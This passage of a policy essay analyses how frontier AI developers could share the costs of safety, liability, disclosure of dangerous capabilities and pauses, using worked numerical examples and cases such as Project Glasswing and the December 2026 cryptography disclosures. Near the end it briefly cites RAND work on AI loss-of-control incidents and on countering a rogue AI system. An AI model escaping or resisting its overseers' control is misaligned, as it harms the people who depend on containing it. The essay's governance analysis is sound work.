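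These totals leave out the safety research that developers fund themselves. OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence is more than 20 times as large as both joint funds combined. No developer is required to pay into the joint funds, and none has promised to contribute next year. A $900 million fund would be about 20 times their combined size and would cost roughly 1% of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. The companies could afford it, so the obstacle must be that each would rather the others paid, or that they do not want to fund work whose results they cannot control.

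### Making developers liable for each other

Developers could also share the cost of an AI catastrophe, much as reactor operators would share the cost of a nuclear accident. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if one company causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier companies must cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on American insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the policyholders of one that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, according to a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

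The proposal addresses the judgment-proof problem. A company that can pay at most $100 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $100 billion or $400 billion, because the victims bear everything above the first $100 billion. Under shared liability, its competitors would pay the excess, so they would have a reason to watch the company. Friedman expects them to negotiate common safety standards and audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, and perhaps form mutual insurers that charge careless members more, as large American law firms have done.

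Suppose five developers can each pay at most $100 billion, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing $400 billion of damage. One of them could halve its chance by spending $0.8 billion a year on safety. This would prevent $2 billion of expected damage a year, so it is worth doing. The table shows who would save that money, in billions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Saved by the developer | Saved by its four rivals | Saved by the victims |
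|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Pool pays once the developer has paid $100 billion | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Pool pays once the developer has paid $50 billion | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0 |

Without a pool, the developer would spend 0.8 on extra care to save 0.5, so it does not take that care. A pool that pays only after the developer has exhausted its own money does not change this calculation. The developer therefore takes no less care than before, which is Friedman's main answer to the worry about moral hazard (the tendency to take more risks when others bear the cost), but it also takes no more. Any improvement has to come from the four rivals. With the pool, they would gain 1.5 if the developer took more care, so they could afford to pay it the missing 0.3, or to pressure it until it gave in.

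If the pool pays earlier, the developer's own saving falls to 0.25 and the rivals must do more to persuade it. Friedman still sees a case for paying earlier, because bankruptcy might destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough or pass its staff and models to a less careful buyer. The rivals' payments could then be loans, and having to repay them would restore some of the company's reason to be careful.

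The formula for dividing the bill could strengthen the incentive to take care. In the example, each developer expects to pay $3 billion a year for accidents at the other four. If extra care reduced its share of each of those bills from a quarter to a fifth, it would save a further $0.6 billion. Its total saving would be $1.1 billion, so it would spend the $0.8 billion on extra care without any pressure from its rivals. For this to work, each developer's share has to depend on how careful it is. Computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure size, and guarding its models better would not reduce any of them. The shares would have to reflect audits or test results, which brings back the difficulties of judging whether a model is safe.

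There is some evidence that companies with a shared fate watch each other. Nine months after Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams, including staff from other operators, inspect and grade plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, attributes this mutual oversight to the fear that one more accident anywhere would turn the public and the regulator against every plant. Congress had introduced retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor four years before the accident, but they had not produced anything similar. Much larger premiums might have, but the history suggests that operators feared losing their industry more than they feared having to pay.

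AI developers would also find it harder to inspect each other than American electricity companies did. Most electricity companies at that time had their own territories and did not compete for customers, so an inspector from a neighbouring plant was no threat. OpenAI would not want Google's engineers to read its training code. A mutual auditor of the kind that Alaga and Schuett propose would avoid part of this problem. Each rival would still be tempted to let the others pay for monitoring, since it would receive only a quarter of the total benefit to the rivals.

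A pool could also shut out newcomers. A start-up with $1 billion could never pay an equal share of a $300 billion excess. Charging by computing power or revenue would make its bill manageable, but established companies would still object to having it as a member. If the start-up caused the $400 billion accident, the established companies would have to pay $399 billion instead of $300 billion. They would therefore have a good financial reason, on top of the usual commercial one, to demand safety standards that only a large company could meet, or to lobby against giving the start-up a licence. A government could exempt companies below a certain size, as Price–Anderson leaves small reactors out of its second layer, provided that companies that small could not cause such an accident. Otherwise it could require them to buy insurance, if insurers would offer it.

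The pool also depends on ordinary liability law. If courts rarely find a developer responsible, as Friedman concedes, its rivals have little to fear. The pool also could not pay for the worst cases. Even by bankrupting themselves, the five developers could raise only $500 billion between them, about 3% of the $16 trillion that Friedman cites as the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Making rivals share the bill will not make a developer more careful if it expects an accident to ruin it anyway, or expects that nobody will be left to sue.

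## Support for those who act early

A common fund can help only after somebody has reported a danger. A developer that reports a dangerous capability in its own model may have to delay the product and answer to regulators while rivals catch up. If it says nothing, it keeps the revenue, and the danger may never be traced back to it.

### Why silence can pay

Suppose that reporting a danger costs a developer 10, and that an unreported danger causes 100 in harm, of which the developer bears 5. The developer will not report the danger, because doing so would cost it 10 and save it only 5. If legal protection and outside help cut the cost of reporting to 4, a developer that knows nobody else has found the danger will report it.

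If all five developers have found the same dangerous capability, each may wait for another to report it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). One report is enough, so a developer gains from reporting only if the other four stay silent. If a report is worth 5 to each developer and costs the reporter 4, developers deciding separately are indifferent between reporting and waiting when each sees an 80% chance that the others will all stay silent, because the expected benefit of reporting (80% of 5) then equals its cost. At that point, each reports about 5% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports is 76%. Cutting the cost of reporting from 4 to 1 lowers that chance to 13%.

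*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts to explain the commercial, legal and practical reasons why those who find dangerous capabilities stay silent. Companies fear that a government office will leak their trade secrets. Checking a capability can be a crime, for instance if the only way to prove that a model can design a controlled substance is to make it. In 2024, many employees and contracted evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no legal protection as whistleblowers. Those willing to report had no obvious office to contact.

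The autumn of 2026 roughly illustrates the commercial cost of restraint. At the start of September, OpenAI said it would initially limit Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, while Anthropic was courting customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI then ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns, which could give Anthropic more room, according to Curry's *OpenAI’s 2026 IPO Delay* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November. These events are weak evidence that restraint costs money, because OpenAI's caution followed a failure of its own and Anthropic might have raised just as much anyway. They could still discourage a board deciding whether to pause.

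Rivals can also cast doubt on a first mover's motives. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April, OpenAI pointed its investors to an analyst's suggestion that a shortage of computing power had influenced the decision, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. Outsiders could not tell how true this was, so an honest developer may get little credit for holding back.

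### What others could offer

In the five-developer example, a developer that pauses alone bears a cost of 4 and gains a benefit of 1.5. Suppose 1 of that cost comes from investigating and securing the model, 1 from delayed sales, and 2 from losing customers permanently to a rival. The table adds one kind of help at a time.

| Help | Cost that remains | Result for a developer that pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
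| None | 4 | −2.5 |
| Rivals do not take its customers | 2 | −0.5 |
| Others also lend staff and share safety findings, saving 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| A fund also repays half the delayed sales | 0.9 | 0.6 |

On these numbers, a promise by rivals not to exploit the pause is worth more than all the other help together. They could agree not to release a model with the same capability, or not to advertise to the pausing developer's customers. Each would give up some sales now in return for the same protection later. But an agreement between competitors not to pursue each other's customers would almost certainly break American antitrust law. A government order requiring every developer to hold back the same capability would protect the developer that paused first without a private agreement.

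Lending staff would reduce the direct costs. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and monitoring during its current delay, is moving more than 100 other employees, and has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Outside security specialists could do some of that work, but a rival's engineers would see too much. Lending computing power would help a victim such as Hugging Face, or a small company that finds a danger, more than a frontier developer, which has idle chips once it stops a training run.

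Sharing safety findings is probably the form of help that requires rivals to give up the least. If a rival has already fixed the fault that caused a developer's pause, sharing its method could end the pause weeks early, and the rival would still have the method.

A developer's report should not expose it to liability, but the developer should remain liable for any harm its model causes. Under a similar scheme in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days usually avoids a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection does not extend to accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. O'Brien and colleagues want similar assurances for developers, along with protection for whistleblowers.

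### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes the boldest promise to help another developer. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

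Almost every term needs a judgement that the Charter assigns to nobody:

- It does not say who decides whether a rival is careful enough, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding that it is not.
- The odds of success are an estimate, and the wording ("might be") makes even the 50% figure an example.
- "Assist" could mean handing over chips, staff and research, or only offering advice.
- Two developers could each have a better-than-even chance. If both had made this promise, it would not settle which of them should stop.

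The clause also does little for a developer that pauses. It favors projects close to AGI, so a careful project that stops for a year may lose its claim to OpenAI's help just when it needs it. However, the clause would relieve a careful leader of pressure from one competitor, and the leader could then slow down.

The legal status of the stop-and-assist commitment in OpenAI's Charter is unclear. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that its new for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the summary of an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer concludes that the commitment "remains binding". That reading is possible, but the memorandum's only explicit duty concerning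 the Charter is to publish it. The memorandum also lists changes that require 21 days' notice to the Attorney General, and amending the Charter is not among them. A rival that expected OpenAI's help could not rely on the memorandum in court, because the rival is not a party to it.

In April 2026, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out a new list of principles that omits the promise. Altman says only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) drew attention to the omission. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company to confirm in its first annual report that it still holds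 to the promise and to describe its preparations for keeping it. Until OpenAI does both, other developers would be unwise to rely on its help.

### Coordinated disclosure, from finder to defender

Software security has a long-established routine for reporting flaws. The finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, and publishes only after they have had time to act. O'Brien and colleagues adapt it to dual-use capabilities, meaning those that can serve both attack and defence:

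1. *A finder identifies the capability.* This could be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. *The finder reports it* to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally a US government office, on a standard form. Developers would have a deadline. For comparison, a 2022 American law sets one of 72 hours for reporting major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
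3. *The coordinator sorts the reports* and sends each serious one to a working group for that kind of danger. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.
4. *Defenders check the finding and respond.* The lead agency takes the most severe threats to the president's National Security Council. The developer tightens security and can hold back the model, and cloud companies can refuse to host it.
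5. *Defenders use the capability themselves*, for example to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does.

In a worked example, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Agencies then use the model to find flaws across several industries and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

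The scheme provides extra time only while attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. An open-weight release can end that period in a day. Reports can also overwhelm the people who have to act on them, especially if developers report everything because they fear punishment.

By late 2026 the United States had pieces of this system:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
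|---|---|---|
| Finders | Tests by developers, outside evaluators and government institutes | Agreed definitions and comparable tests |
| Duty to report | California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The federal reporting order that O'Brien and colleagues discussed, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| Protection for finders | SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety | Similar cover for outside researchers |
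| Coordinator | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a contact point for voluntary testing | One office with the mandate and budget to receive and distribute all reports |
| Exchange between companies | A 2025 agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information on threats and capabilities | Developers outside the forum |
| Defenders | Agencies for cyber, biological and nuclear threats | A clear owner for deception and loss of control |

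SB 53's definition of an incident mostly covers events such as theft, injury and loss of control. If a model does alarmingly well on a test but no such event occurs, its developer may have no incident to report, although the law separately requires the developer to summarize some of its risk assessments.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something close to the last step in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not make it generally available. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave early access to large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

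Anthropic gave up some sales and paid for much of the searching. The partners contributed staff time, and anyone who uses their software benefits. Competitors such as Google were among the recipients, which shows that a developer can help its rivals with defence without telling them how it trained the model.

Flaws have been found much faster than they have been fixed. In November, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total was marked as fixed. The ledger may miss some repairs, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

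The form of the help probably contributed to the backlog. Credits pay for finding flaws, which the model had already made cheap. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they still have to check each report, write a patch and make sure it breaks nothing. If Anthropic's $4 million all went to the outstanding flaws, it would come to about $820 per flaw. A better-balanced programme would have spent more on maintainers' time.

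In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks and called for "collective action", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Flaws in the mathematics of encryption are harder to handle, because no single maintainer can patch them. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

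In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither finding affected any system in use. The December weaknesses were in systems that people rely on, so publishing the details could have helped attackers before defenders had responded.

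The government made the first public move on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American systems to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum as well as ordinary computers. That night several technology companies told everyone else to do the same. Some of them knew more than the public. The head of the internet company Cloudflare wrote that "we were briefed on something" but could not give details, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*.

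The secrecy made the warning harder to interpret. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, while a second government statement the same day said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true if the attacks are still difficult to carry out. But a hospital deciding whether to replace its equipment this year could not tell which of its systems were affected.

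OpenAI and Anthropic paid for the research and for moving their own systems. They now intend to finish the move in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. Their statement offers no money for anyone else's move. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA told system owners to list everything that depends on vulnerable cryptography and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. Taxpayers will pay for this in government systems, and companies and their customers will pay for it elsewhere. A security executive warned in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough. The federal government's deadline for completing the switch is 2030.

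New encryption also cannot protect data that somebody has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A few months' notice is valuable for a payment system, whose messages soon lose their importance, but much less so for medical or intelligence records that a foreign agency stole last year.

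Two companies that made the same kind of discovery both reported it, avoiding the volunteer's dilemma, in which each party waits for another to act. They had relatively little to lose by reporting, because the flaw was in other people's mathematics and neither had to withdraw a product. A developer that finds a serious fault in its own best-selling model faces a much harder choice.

### Mutual aid between states

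States have an older model for helping whoever is dealing with a dangerous accident. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they adopted two conventions within five months. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The other, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, arranges the help:

- *Request.* A state can ask any other member for help, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whether or not the accident began on its own territory. It says what it needs. The others must quickly decide whether they can help and on what terms, but have no duty to agree.
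- *Direction.* Unless the states agree otherwise, the one that asked is in overall charge on its own territory. The helping state appoints someone to supervise its own people and equipment.
- *Reimbursement.* A state can help for free. If it does not, the state that asked repays its costs. In deciding whether to charge, the helper has to consider where the accident began and the needs of developing countries, among other things.
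- *Legal protection.* The state that asked generally deals with claims against the helpers, and both sides must protect confidential information.

Members also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send, so nobody has to start by searching for them.

For AI, the rule on payment would need the most change. If an American developer's agents attacked a Brazilian hospital network, Brazil would be the one to request help and, by default, pay for it. An AI convention could have the developer's home state pay first and then recover the money from the developer. Directing the response would also be harder, because agents can run in data centres in several countries at once, and no single state could order all of them to shut down. The new US–China channel might carry the warning, but the agreement behind it does not cover sending help.

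RAND, an American research organisation, and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, have both proposed ways to prepare for losing control of an AI system. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that governments and developers plan for detection, escalation and containment before an emergency. These plans would cover an earlier stage than the nuclear convention, which is designed for accidents that are already obvious. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines last resorts, such as shutting down the internet or using specialised AI to hunt down the rogue system, and finds the available options inadequate. Help that arrives while one company can still switch off its own machines is therefore likely to achieve far more than a large international effort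 later.

### Paying for a pause without rewarding carelessness

Fully compensating a developer that admits a dangerous fault and pauses would also weaken its incentive to prevent such faults. Suppose that spending 0.5 on precautions cuts a developer's chance of building a model with a dangerous fault from 50% to 10%. If the model has the fault, pausing costs the developer 4, while continuing costs it 1.5, its own share of the harm. It will pause only if compensation is at least 2.5. But if compensation exceeds 2.75, each fault costs the developer less than 1.25, so cutting the chance of one by 40 percentage points is no longer worth 0.5.

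A payment between 2.5 and 2.75 therefore makes the developer both careful and willing to stop. No real fund could set a payment that precisely, and if the precautions cost 0.7, no payment would achieve both.

Requiring negligent developers to repay the fund would encourage precautions. Suppose the fund pays 2.6 for each pause and reclaims it if an investigation finds negligence, which happens in half of the cases where a developer skipped the precautions. A careless developer then expects to pay 2.7 per pause and a careful one 1.4, so the precautions are worth buying even if they cost 0.7. But a careless developer that has just discovered a fault would expect to lose 2.7 by reporting it and only 1.5 by keeping quiet, so the scheme would also have to punish concealment, for instance with a one-in-four chance of a fine of 5. Embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers would make concealment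 easier to detect.

Payments could also encourage developers to raise false alarms. If a pause costs 4 and the fund pays 2.6, a developer that invents a danger and pauses still loses 1.4. But a developer whose model is late anyway, perhaps because its chips have not arrived, may lose only 1 by announcing a pause, and would profit by 1.6. OpenAI's remarks about Mythos show how hard it is for outsiders to tell a safety delay from a supply problem. A fund can limit this abuse by repaying part of the costs it can check, such as investigators' pay and repairs, and very little of the sales a company says it lost.

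Independent confirmation is the other safeguard, and how hard it is depends on the danger. If an attack runs in a few hours, its finder can send others the code so they can see it work. An attack that merely speeds up an impractically long calculation is much harder to check, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, and even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. Discoveries can be confirmed even when they are kept secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the December discovery was new and valid.

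Confirming a danger takes time. A developer that raised the alarm in good faith should keep any emergency payment it received in the meantime, even if the danger turns out not to be real. Otherwise developers will wait until they are certain before raising the alarm.

Aid can also spread dangerous capabilities. Staff on loan may learn how a model works, a partner with early access may misuse the model or lose control of its account, and chips lent for an investigation could also be used to train the next model. The lender can often avoid this by sending results instead of access. Anthropic could run its model on a maintainer's code and report the flaws it finds with suggested patches, though this would be slower and give maintainers less freedom to search for themselves. Under a stop-and-assist promise, the developer that stopped could send its security and safety staff but withhold its training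 methods, which would do less to speed up the project it was helping.
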